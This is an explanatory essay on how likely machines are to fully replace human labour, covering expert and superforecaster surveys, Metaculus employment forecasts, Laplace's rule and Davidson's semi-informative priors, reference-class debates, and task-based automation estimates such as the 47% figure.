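
The study's main measure of work is the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% in January 2025. Respondents forecast it twice, first based on their own expectations about AI and then assuming that the rapid scenario comes true. The table shows the median forecasts.

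| Group | 2030, own expectations | 2030, if rapid | 2050, own expectations | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

If AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, the typical economist still expects more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050. AI experts' forecast differs by one percentage point. Some of the expected decline comes from an ageing population rather than AI. The median economist expects a participation rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute to AI the 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios, which is roughly 10 million people.

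That attribution is rough because the scenarios may differ in more than the pace of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the problem with an election. A forecast of the economy if the opposition wins may be gloomy only because a bad economy would make the opposition win. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may have more investment or more political upheaval than one with slow progress, and either could affect employment. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gap as the effect of moving between scenarios.

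The 55% figure for labour force participation is evidence that machines have a low probability of fully replacing human labour by 2050. Participation is an imperfect measure of this because it includes people looking for work and counts someone with five paid hours a week the same as someone with fifty. But the same economists put unemployment in 2050 at 6% under rapid progress, which would leave about 52% of adults in jobs. Total hours could be near zero only if nearly all of those jobs involved very few hours.

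Medians also leave out the extremes, which matter most here. Respondents named a level that they thought participation had a 10% chance of falling below. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' median answer for 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5%. Karger and colleagues also fitted a curve to each economist's answers and averaged the curves, which gave about a 14% chance of participation below 45% in that scenario. Since the economists gave the rapid scenario itself a 14% chance, it adds about 2 percentage points (14% of 14%) to the overall probability of participation below 45% in 2050. It can add no more than that to the probability of participation near zero. How much less it adds depends on the shape of the fitted curves, because nobody asked the economists about anything more extreme than their 10%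 level.

The rapid scenario also falls short of assuming that machines could do all human work, because it has AI surpassing people only at "most" tasks. It describes only 2030, so each respondent had to imagine the next twenty years of AI progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

These figures don't determine what happens after 2050. Under the economists' rapid forecast, participation would fall from 62% in 2026 to 55% in 2050. If it kept falling by the same number of points each year, it would reach zero around 2240. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would still be at 1% around 2850. It could also level off permanently at 50%, or collapse in 2060 once machines mastered the last few tasks. All four paths are consistent with the forecast for 2050, so a probability that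 machines will ever fully replace human labour has to come from another source.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic future mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the forecasts' variance, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts.

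Their method is equivalent to randomly drawing a scenario using the average probabilities, then one of the economists, and then an outcome from that economist's forecast for that scenario. The results vary partly because the scenarios have different average outcomes and partly because outcomes vary within each scenario. Each of these parts is divided into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists. The shares for labour force participation are as follows.

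| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Individual uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about what would happen within a given scenario for AI progress. Economists also disagree about how likely the scenarios are. A quarter of them give the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect because the typical forecasts for slow and rapid progress are only 4.2 percentage points apart. Moving 13 points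 of probability from slow to rapid lowers expected participation by about half a point, compared with an overall standard deviation of 6.7 points.

The comparison with LEAP supports this. Its members thought rapid progress more likely, yet their economic forecasts were much the same.

The result is less secure for 2050 than for 2030. Two economists can agree that 2030 will match the rapid scenario but disagree about how much better AI will be by 2050. The method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects, although it is about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they collected full ranges only for rapid progress and for respondents' overall expectations. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate is therefore also counted as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues accept that people may have pictured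 different capabilities under the same label, but judge from the written reasons that this had limited influence.

With those reservations, the study suggests that adoption and demand for human work deserve the most attention in estimating the probability of labour replacement, at least for the next few decades. A forecaster who became certain of rapid progress by 2030, but otherwise agreed with these economists, would still expect most adults to be in the labour force in 2050.

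### LEAP's timelines and later forecasts

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as the human labour and still qualify.

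Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens. The AI Impacts questionnaire needs the same two-step format. The median expert answered 80%, with a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 if it happens. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The 2050 date from this wave is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. Multiplying the experts' medians gives unconditional probabilities of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 includes the possibility that it arrives later.

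HLMI also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should be no more likely to be feasible by 2100 than the AGI that LEAP's experts were asked about. The AI researchers' pooled curve gives HLMI a little under an 80% chance by then. Either the researchers are more optimistic than LEAP's experts, or they were thinking of something easier than their question described.

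Respondents in the same wave were asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The median expert put its probability at only about 20% by 2039, so must think the obstacles are considerable. The economists in the Karger study mentioned several things that could slow the spread of AI, including shortages of energy and chips and the time needed to build data centres.

Governments could also intervene. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds that on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already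 released both models.

The ninth wave also asked for forecasts to 2100 under different scenarios. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Under rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. Rapid progress therefore makes early feasibility more likely, but it also makes a disaster that interrupts research or adoption more likely, so a forecaster who raises her estimate of AI progress should also raise her estimate of disruption.

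### Forecasting a future vote

No statistical office will announce that AGI has arrived, and people may disagree for years about whether it has. LEAP therefore asks about a vote of its panel, which can at least be counted. This kind of question is easy to misread, as the dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios showed.

The panel's 23% for rapid progress was an expected share of votes, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quoted the question, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. A critic in the discussion under the institute's announcement compared the mistake to reading a forecast vote share of 55% as a 55% chance of winning an election.

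The share of the panel that someone expects to choose "rapid" can differ widely from the probability they give to rapid progress. Bea, an imaginary panellist, thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it isn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. Her expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Carl, another imaginary panellist, is certain that progress will not be rapid, but he thinks 26% of the panel are enthusiasts who will choose "rapid" regardless, so he also answers 26%.

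Bea's best answer also depends on how the institute scores her. If the penalty is the square of her error, she should give the average, 26%. If it is the size of the error itself, she should give 10%, the share she thinks most likely. A busy panellist may instead report a probability of rapid progress. The institute cannot tell from its later correction which question each person had in mind.

The first reports contained a second error. Panellists choose the best match of three scenarios, so "slow" would also win if AI stopped improving in 2027 and never reached what the slow scenario describes. Likewise, a vote for "rapid" would mean only that it was the closest description. The scenario probabilities in the Karger study are real probabilities, but they have the same limitation because they concern which description a panel would find closest.

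The later AGI question is about the chance of a majority, which avoids confusing shares with probabilities, but it still measures beliefs about other people's beliefs. Such beliefs are a reasonable substitute if the later panel will know much more than today's forecasters and has no strong reason to misjudge what it sees. Both conditions may hold for 2030, although LEAP is a three-year project, so the institute would have to call its members back to vote.

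For 2100, the vote is close to hypothetical, because few current panellists will be alive and no one can reward them for having been right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists ways of encouraging honest long-run forecasts among the institute's projects. One conceivable method is a chain, in which panellists in 2026 predict the answers of a panel in 2036, whose members predict those of a panel in 2046, and so on. Each panel could receive a score within a decade. But if every panel shared the same mistaken assumption, all of them could score well without learning anything about 2100.

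### Employment to 2035

Forecasters can instead predict nearer-term outcomes that official statistics will settle. Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, collects such predictions about American jobs. In October 2026 the median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* put total employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. The site gives recent forecasts more weight. Five professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on at least 75 settled questions, also take part and must explain their answers.

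The hub's forecasters expect the average working week to be nearly two hours (about 5%) shorter by 2035. Together with 4% fewer workers, that would mean roughly 9% fewer paid hours, a measure closer to the definition of labour replacement than a participation rate is. The forecasts also assume a broadly stable world population, so they exclude futures in which work ends because humanity dies out.

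The medians come from small groups and have wide ranges around them. By 5 June 2026, 37 people had forecast employment in 2035, according to the statistics dashboard for Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026). Their combined median was then a fall of 2%, and the middle half of the distribution ran from a fall of 10.4% to a rise of 5.7%. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that one professional, Ľuboš Saloky, expects a fall of about 11%, including discouraged workers who leave the labour force. Another, Patrick Molgaard, expects displacement to lag behind capability, citing photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after 2010 although their work was already obsolete.

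Metaculus attributes the expected decline in employment mainly to AI, partly because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over the decade. But when Metaculus asked forecasters to assume that AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level, their June median for 2035 was a fall of 0.2%, compared with 2% without that assumption. On these figures, further AI progress accounts for less than two points of the five-point gap between the hub's June forecast and the official projection. The rest could come from the spread of existing AI or from causes unrelated to AI. The comparison is rough because only 29 people answered the conditional question.

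## Reference classes and base rates

To estimate a probability for 2100, a forecaster can choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative, and start from the base rate, which is how often the event happened among them. Nobody has ever automated all human work, so she needs a way to derive a probability from a count of zero.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating an event's probability from its past record in the eighteenth century, while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. He supposed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before anyone has watched a sunrise, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary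 success and one imaginary failure to the record. Someone who has seen three sunrises in three days, and knows nothing else, should give 80% to a fourth, although the raw frequency is 100%.

Laplace's rule also works for events that have never happened. AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it will have gone seventy years without building machines that can do everything people do. If each year is a trial, the chance of success in 2027 is 1/72. The chance of failing every year up to 2100 is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 144/145, which simplifies to 71/145, or 49%. The rule therefore gives a 51% probability that such machines will be feasible by 2100.

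*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains why that figure is too high. The rule gives success a probability of one half before the first trial. Applied in 1956 with years as trials, it would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have rejected these numbers, and today's 51% comes from the same assumption that the first trial has even odds of success.

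### Davidson's model

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the probability that the first trial succeeds. If this is 1/a, then after n failures the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(a + n), and the chance of at least one success in m further trials is

m / (a + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case a = 2. Davidson's central choice is a = 300, so the hazard rate (the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already) starts at 1/300 in 1956 and falls to 1/370 after seventy years without the event. For the 74 years from 2027 to 2100, the formula gives 74/443, or about 17%. With a = 100 it gives about 30%, and with a = 1,000 about 6%.

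The choice of *a* therefore matters a great deal, but a probability for one year's research is hard to judge directly. A commenter under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Epoch AI's visual guide to the model, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability, and calls the approach useless. Restating the choice in terms of longer periods partly answers the objection. Setting *a* = 300 is equivalent to saying in 1956 that the project had a 25% chance of succeeding within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years. Those probabilities can be compared with history, though only loosely.

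Davidson compares them with four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** Davidson lists eleven successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that failed, so Davidson's conservative estimate from this class is 1/300 and the optimistic one is 1/50.
- **Transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build now.** There are perhaps ten of these, and it would be surprising if even one arrived every decade or two, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100.
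- **Developments that transformed work and society.** These are so rare that the figure should be below about 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research, according to data from AI Impacts.

Davidson considers the first class the most informative and the last the least, although the last has the best data. Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak", and others could reasonably arrive at figures three times higher or lower.

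The other settings have less effect. Davidson also considers doubling the weight of each failure, which lowers the 17% to about 14%. A sceptic might count failures from 5000 BC, because people have tried to save themselves work since the first societies. When Davidson weights each year by its technical progress, which was very slow for most of that time, everything before 1956 counts for only 139 trials, and the figure for 2100 falls from 17% to about 13%.

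Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase, either in the total amount of AI research ever done or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of as a calendar year. Both quantities were growing fast in 2021, so the years ahead would contain many more trials than the same number of past years. The central estimate for 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Averaging over all of these, Davidson arrived at 8% for 2036 and 20% for 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

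These estimates concern AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less. Full automation, like HLMI, also covers physical work, so it should be less probable. Davidson concedes that the method is too coarse to reflect small changes in definition like this one.

A larger difficulty is that "every occupation" may cover several separate problems. Assuming that three are unsolved and that their difficulties are independent, Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each and gets a 0.8% chance of solving all three by 2036, compared with 20% for a single problem. Over a century, the chances are 22% and 61%. A method that solved one problem would probably help with the others, so the chance of solving all three is likely to be higher than these figures.

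Davidson also deliberately left out of the model how good AI has become. The aim was to work out what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that it had not yet succeeded. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey brought their date for HLMI forward by eighteen years. But in the calendar-year version of the model, the hazard rate fell slightly over the same period because two more years had passed without success.

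### Adding a chance of never

In Davidson's formula, the probability of feasibility approaches 100% as m grows without limit. With a = 300, it reaches 50% in 2395 and 90% in 5347. As with the curves fitted to the survey answers, the eventual certainty comes from an assumption, in this case that every trial has some chance of success.

To remove the assumption, a forecaster can reserve some never-mass at the start. Suppose that in 1956 she gives a 10% probability to full automation being impossible. Seventy years of failure are certain if it is impossible. If it is possible and a = 300, they have a probability of 299/369, or 81%. By Bayes' theorem, her never-mass is now

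0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81) = 12%

and her probability of feasibility by 2100 is 88% × 17%, or about 15%. Her curve levels off at 88% instead of 100%.

The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

| First-trial probability | Feasible by 2100, no never-mass | Never-mass today, if 10% in 1956 | Feasible by 2100, with never-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 51% | 89% | 6% |
| 1/50 | 38% | 21% | 30% |
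| 1/100 | 30% | 16% | 26% |
| 1/300 | 17% | 12% | 15% |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 11% | 6% |

In the first row, a forecaster who expected success almost at once, and allowed even a small chance that the task was impossible, would by now have to be nearly convinced that it was impossible. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. In the lower rows, seventy years is too short a time to show much about whether the task is possible, so the probability that it is impossible stays close to the forecaster's starting value. Davidson set that value by intuition, at 10% in the central estimate and 20% in the low one.

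### Past cases of replacement

The figures so far have been for whether machines could replace human labour. To estimate whether they will, people on each side of the argument appeal to different historical precedents and arrive at very different probabilities.

| Past cases | What happened | Figure suggested for full replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Two centuries of mechanisation | No year ended with machines doing almost all paid work | 27% by 2100 (Laplace's rule, one trial a year) |
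| 270 US occupations listed in 1950 | Automation eliminated one in sixty years | Practically 0% by 2100 |
| Working horses | Machines took over nearly all their work | 67% once machines can do everything (Laplace's rule, one success in one trial) |
| Major economic transitions | Two in roughly 10,000 years | 1.5% by 2100 counting years, up to 27% counting technical progress |

As farms mechanised, the share of American workers in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. Yet people found other work, and many conclude from this that workers displaced by machines always will.

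Two hundred years without full replacement is weaker evidence than it sounds. When something has not happened in n independent trials, its chance per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. The record is therefore compatible with a hazard rate of 1.5% a year, which would make full replacement 67% likely by 2100. The bigger problem is that those years tested only partial automation. Tractors and looms each did a few kinds of work, and displaced workers moved to jobs that no machine could do. The record is good evidence that partial automation does not end paid work, and a forecaster who expects AI to remain partial should give it heavy weight. It is much weaker evidence about a time when machines can also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to.

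**Occupations.** The economist James Bessen checked which of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census had since disappeared. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports that automation had eliminated one of them, the elevator operator.

At that rate, clearing the list would take about 16,000 years. If each occupation faced the same small risk independently, the chance of all of them going by 2100 would be effectively zero. But people who expect full automation reject the assumption of independence, because they think one general technology could take over many occupations within a short time. The record can't rule this out, because it covers sixty years in which no such technology existed.

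The count of one also depends on how Bessen classified the losses. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 occupations disappeared because demand for them fell, and five, including telegraph operators, because their technology became obsolete. Machines arguably did replace telegraph operators, since newer machines now carry the messages, and adding all five occupations would raise the count from one to six.

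Counting occupations is also a poor way to track hours. Farming lost nearly all of its share of the workforce in the twentieth century, but the count would still treat it as a surviving occupation because some farmers remain. Bessen himself draws a modest lesson from the figures, arguing in Time's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* that the automation of entire jobs is an unrealistic picture of both technology and human work. His paper *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) found that occupations that use computers, including highly routine ones, had grown faster than others since 1980. This evidence concerns computers that did part of a job and left the rest to a person.

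The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in the early 1980s that human workers might be displaced as horses were in farming, where tractors first reduced their role and then eliminated it. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. For decades before that decline, mechanisation had increased demand for horses. Railways created much of this demand, because goods and passengers had to be carried short distances to and from stations. A forecaster counting years in 1900 would have found a long record of mechanisation and demand for horses growing together.

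This is the best historical example of a machine that can do all the main work of a whole class of workers more cheaply, a situation missing from the mechanisation record. It is therefore evidence about the adoption and demand factors, but not about whether such a machine can be built for human work. The 67% would still have to be multiplied by the probability that it can be built.

The replacement of horses by engines is a single case, and horses differ from people in important ways. A horse's economic value lay mostly in pulling and carrying, so an engine had to do only a few things to replace it. People, unlike horses, can own the machines that might replace them, spend money and vote for restrictions on those machines. As customers, they may also prefer to have a person do certain things. This last difference is only partial, because most of the horses that remain in rich countries are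 kept for sport and company, where people want a horse in particular.

One reference class is economic transitions, and the usual examples are the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two such events in about 10,000 years give a hazard rate of 1 in 5,000 per year, or a 1.5% probability by 2100. But technology now changes far more in a century than it did in most ancient millennia. Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technical progress, which gives a much higher bound of 1/130. Used in the formula as the first-trial probability, 1/130 gives 27% by 2100. A forecaster therefore has to choose whether to measure history in years or in technical progress, and the choice changes the answer eighteenfold.

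Both of these transitions changed what nearly everyone did for a living, but nearly everyone kept working. They help show how often changes as large as full automation happen, which is useful to anyone inclined to dismiss it as too dramatic to be possible. In a base rate for the replacement of human labour, however, they count as two more cases in which it did not happen.

### The reference class problem

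The figures in the last table range from almost zero to 67% because they rest on different reference classes, not because of arithmetic errors. An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can depend on which class we use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A life insurer faces it with a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons, since smokers and marathon runners die at different rates.

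The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer with enough customers, for example, can use figures for smokers who run. This advice is hard to apply to full automation because no economy yet has machines that can do all human work, and every broader class includes cases that differ from such an economy in some way that might be decisive.

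Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects people who treat probability as degree of belief, as well as those who define it as frequency. A theory that allows any consistent set of beliefs escapes the problem but gives no guidance. Someone who accepts that evidence such as past frequencies should constrain her beliefs has to say which frequencies, and so faces the problem again.

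On Hájek's view, every probability is conditional on something, so "the probability of replacement given that this is another wave of mechanisation" and "the probability of replacement given that we are in the position of horses" are different quantities and do not contradict each other. This still leaves open which one to act on. That depends on whether AI will be able to do the work that displaced people would otherwise move to, which counting past cases cannot settle.

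Large amounts of data can ease the reference class problem in some settings. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish estimating one individual probability from making predictions about many individuals at once, and argue that scale helps with the second. A hospital predicting outcomes for a million patients can benefit from this. Full automation is one event, so a forecaster who picks the wrong class for it has no large set of other outcomes that would reveal the mistake.

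### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters often call reasoning from reference classes the "outside view", a term associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. His best-known example is a team he belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in about two years. One of them, when asked, recalled that roughly 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Its estimate, based on detailed knowledge of its own plans (the "inside view"), was less accurate than one based on the record of comparable teams.

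The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for an outside view of AI. In one exercise he asked experts in various branches of the field what fraction of the distance to human ability their branch had covered in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. Many gave small fractions; the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered 5% for reasoning by analogy. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take four hundred years. Hanson's own estimate was around three centuries.

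This approach is attractive because experts know their own field's past better than they know the future. Its weak point is the percentage, because to say that a field has come 5% of the way, an expert needs to know the whole distance, which is most of what the forecaster was trying to find out. If the true figure was 20%, the same calculation gives a century. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, which is a poor assumption if money and computing power are growing quickly.

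Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, objects to the term itself. Two years earlier, after reviewing the research on superforecasters, Kokotajlo had urged people to take the outside view far more often. By 2021, Kokotajlo thought the concept was doing more harm than good, because people had stretched it well beyond reference classes to include analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange-sounding claims. Good evidence supports the original method in cases like Kahneman's, and people were using that evidence to justify the rest.

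Under these stricter definitions, Hanson's exercise is a trend extrapolation based on expert judgement, and the horse comparison is an analogy. Davidson's use of mathematical conjectures is reference class forecasting, although it is doubtful that the class fits. Each method may be useful, but Kahneman's example of the curriculum team doesn't support the first two.

Kokotajlo also quotes someone who claimed that, since nobody has ever seen human-level AI arrive, any attempt to understand it must rely on the outside view. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many such arrivals to count. Its supporters can fairly answer that the inside view suffers from the same lack of experience, and that people reasoning from the details of a new technology have nothing to correct their enthusiasm. Both points are sound, and together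 they are a reason to use several reference classes with little weight on any of them, as Davidson does, and to be ready to revise the result substantially.

### How far other evidence has to move the figure

Davidson's model with 10% never-mass gives about 15% for feasibility by 2100, while the AI researchers' pooled answer for HLMI was a little under 80%. In odds, these are roughly 3 to 17 and 4 to 1, which differ by a factor of 23. To move from 15% to 80%, a forecaster must therefore believe that all the evidence the model leaves out, above all what AI systems can now do, is about 23 times as likely if full feasibility comes by 2100 as if it does not. The factor would be about 12 if the model used a first-trial probability of 1/100, and about 65 if it used 1/1,000.

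Moving from a base rate of 15% to a probability of 80% takes evidence about 23 times as likely if machines will fully replace human labour as if they won't. That is demanding, but strong evidence can be enough. For example, a positive result has this strength when a medical test detects 92% of cases and gives a false alarm in 4% of healthy people. A few impressive demonstrations don't justify the move if they would have been nearly as likely either way. The base rate doesn't rule out 80%, however, and a sceptic who stays at 15% because a base-rate model gives that figure has overlooked most of the evidence.

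Past technologies provide some evidence of how long the later steps, from feasibility to actual replacement, might take. According to Fox News, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, and Americans took another fifty years to feel comfortable riding in one. A forecaster could collect many such delays to build a reasonable reference class for adoption. There is no comparable reference class for lasting demand for human work, because no society has yet had machines that could do all of that work.

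## Estimates built up from tasks, occupations and capability trends

Davidson's model deliberately leaves out AI's current abilities, but two other kinds of estimate start from them. One adds up judgements about whether a machine could do each occupation or task. The other measures how fast AI is improving and extends the trend to a date.

### What the 47% figure means

The best-known estimate of the first kind is that 47% of US employment is at high risk of automation. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) reached it in three steps.

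They began with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes each occupation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations they felt confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1.

They then used these 70 cases to train a classifier, a program that predicts labels. Its inputs were nine O*NET ratings of things they thought were hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations, which together cover 97% of US jobs, could be automated.

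Finally, they counted the jobs in occupations with a probability above 70%, which made up 47% of employment. Another 19% of jobs had probabilities between 30% and 70%, and 33% were below 30%.

The 47% is therefore a share of jobs that depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 30% would have made it 66%. It also differs from the share of jobs that the model predicts machines could do, which is between 39% and 70% if the probabilities are right, depending on where the occupations fall within the three bands. None of these figures is a probability that machines will be able to do every job. Someone could accept the 47% and still give complete automation no chance, because a third of employment is in occupations that the classifier rated as unlikely to be automatable.

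The time frame is also vague. Frey and Osborne wrote of "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to forecast how many people would have jobs.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It would rank a randomly chosen occupation labelled automatable above a randomly chosen one labelled non-automatable about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier can therefore reproduce the group's judgements from the nine ratings, but it would also have reproduced any mistake the whole group made about what machines could do. The method pulls the probability towards 50% for any occupation unlike the 70 in the training set, so a figure near 50% can mean either that a job is borderline or that it is unlike those 70.

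### Different labels and smaller units

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, tested the labels by asking larger groups to classify the same 70 occupations. The original labels put 37 of them at risk. On average, 101 robotics experts classified 29.0 as at risk within two decades, 200 AI experts 31.1, and 473 readers of a news website 36.5.

Walsh did not retrain the classifier on the new answers, so the survey doesn't correct the 47% figure, though fewer positive labels would presumably lower it. The disagreement within each group of experts may matter more. The standard deviation was more than ten occupations in both groups, so two experts working alone could easily have produced very different training sets. Respondents who expected human-level AI later also tended to mark fewer occupations as at risk. Their answers about particular jobs may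 therefore have come partly from a general view of AI, which a job-by-job estimate is supposed to replace.

Another objection is that an occupation is too large a unit. Frey and Osborne gave all bookkeepers the same probability, although one may spend the day entering figures and another talking to clients. In a 2016 study for the OECD, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey that asked individual workers what tasks they did. They kept the 70% cut-off and found that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk.

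The estimate fell from 47% to 9% because Arntz and her colleagues accounted for the variety of work within each occupation. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the drop does not reflect new evidence about machines. Because few people do only easily automated tasks, many jobs moved from above the 70% cut-off to below it. A job just below 70% is no longer counted, even though its estimated probability of automation is still high.

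An analyst with a list of tasks still has to decide how much each one matters. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. By one earlier method's estimate, language models could help with 44% of their tasks, including keeping records and planning treatments, but those tasks take up only about 16% of their working time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the top 25 occupations on a widely reported list of those most exposed to AI.

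The 47% figure has since reappeared with a different meaning. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that today's language models could considerably speed up at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. This is a share of occupations rather than jobs, and it refers to saving time on tasks rather than doing the whole job. Wan and colleagues point out that such savings don't guarantee either higher productivity or job losses.

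### From each occupation to all of them

Knowing that each of 700 occupations has a 95% chance of being automatable by 2100 isn't enough to work out the chance that all of them will be.

If each of 700 occupations has a 95% chance of becoming automatable, and the occupations are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95^700, or about 3 in 10^16. If they are completely dependent, so that either all of them become automatable or none does, the chance is 95%. Both answers are consistent with the same estimates for the individual occupations.

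The obvious reason to expect dependence is that if engineers build an AI that can learn any job about as well as a person can, most occupations will become automatable at around the same time. The table shows how this affects the result. The first column is the chance that such a general AI arrives by 2100. The second is the chance that each occupation becomes automatable, independently of the others, if no general AI arrives. The third is the chance that an occupation can't be automated even by a general AI, for a reason specific to that occupation.

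| General AI arrives | Each occupation's chance without it | Each occupation's chance of resisting it | Any one occupation automatable | All 700 automatable | At least 693 (99%) automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | – | 95% | 3 in 10^16 | 6 in a billion |
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 0% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.1% | 95% | 45% | 90% |
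| 90% | 50% | 1% | 94% | 0.08% | 54% |

In the first four rows, the probability of full automation is almost exactly the probability of general AI. The figures for occupations add almost nothing, so a forecaster might as well estimate the chance of general AI directly.

The last two rows show that a shared cause does not always make full automation likely. Even if general AI is 90% likely, a 1% chance that each occupation resists it makes it almost certain that at least one will. The probability that every occupation is automated, which is the condition in the AI researchers' question about full automation of labour (FAOL), is then below 0.1%. If the threshold is 99% of occupations, the probability is still 54%. This may be one reason why the researchers gave such late dates for FAOL after naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

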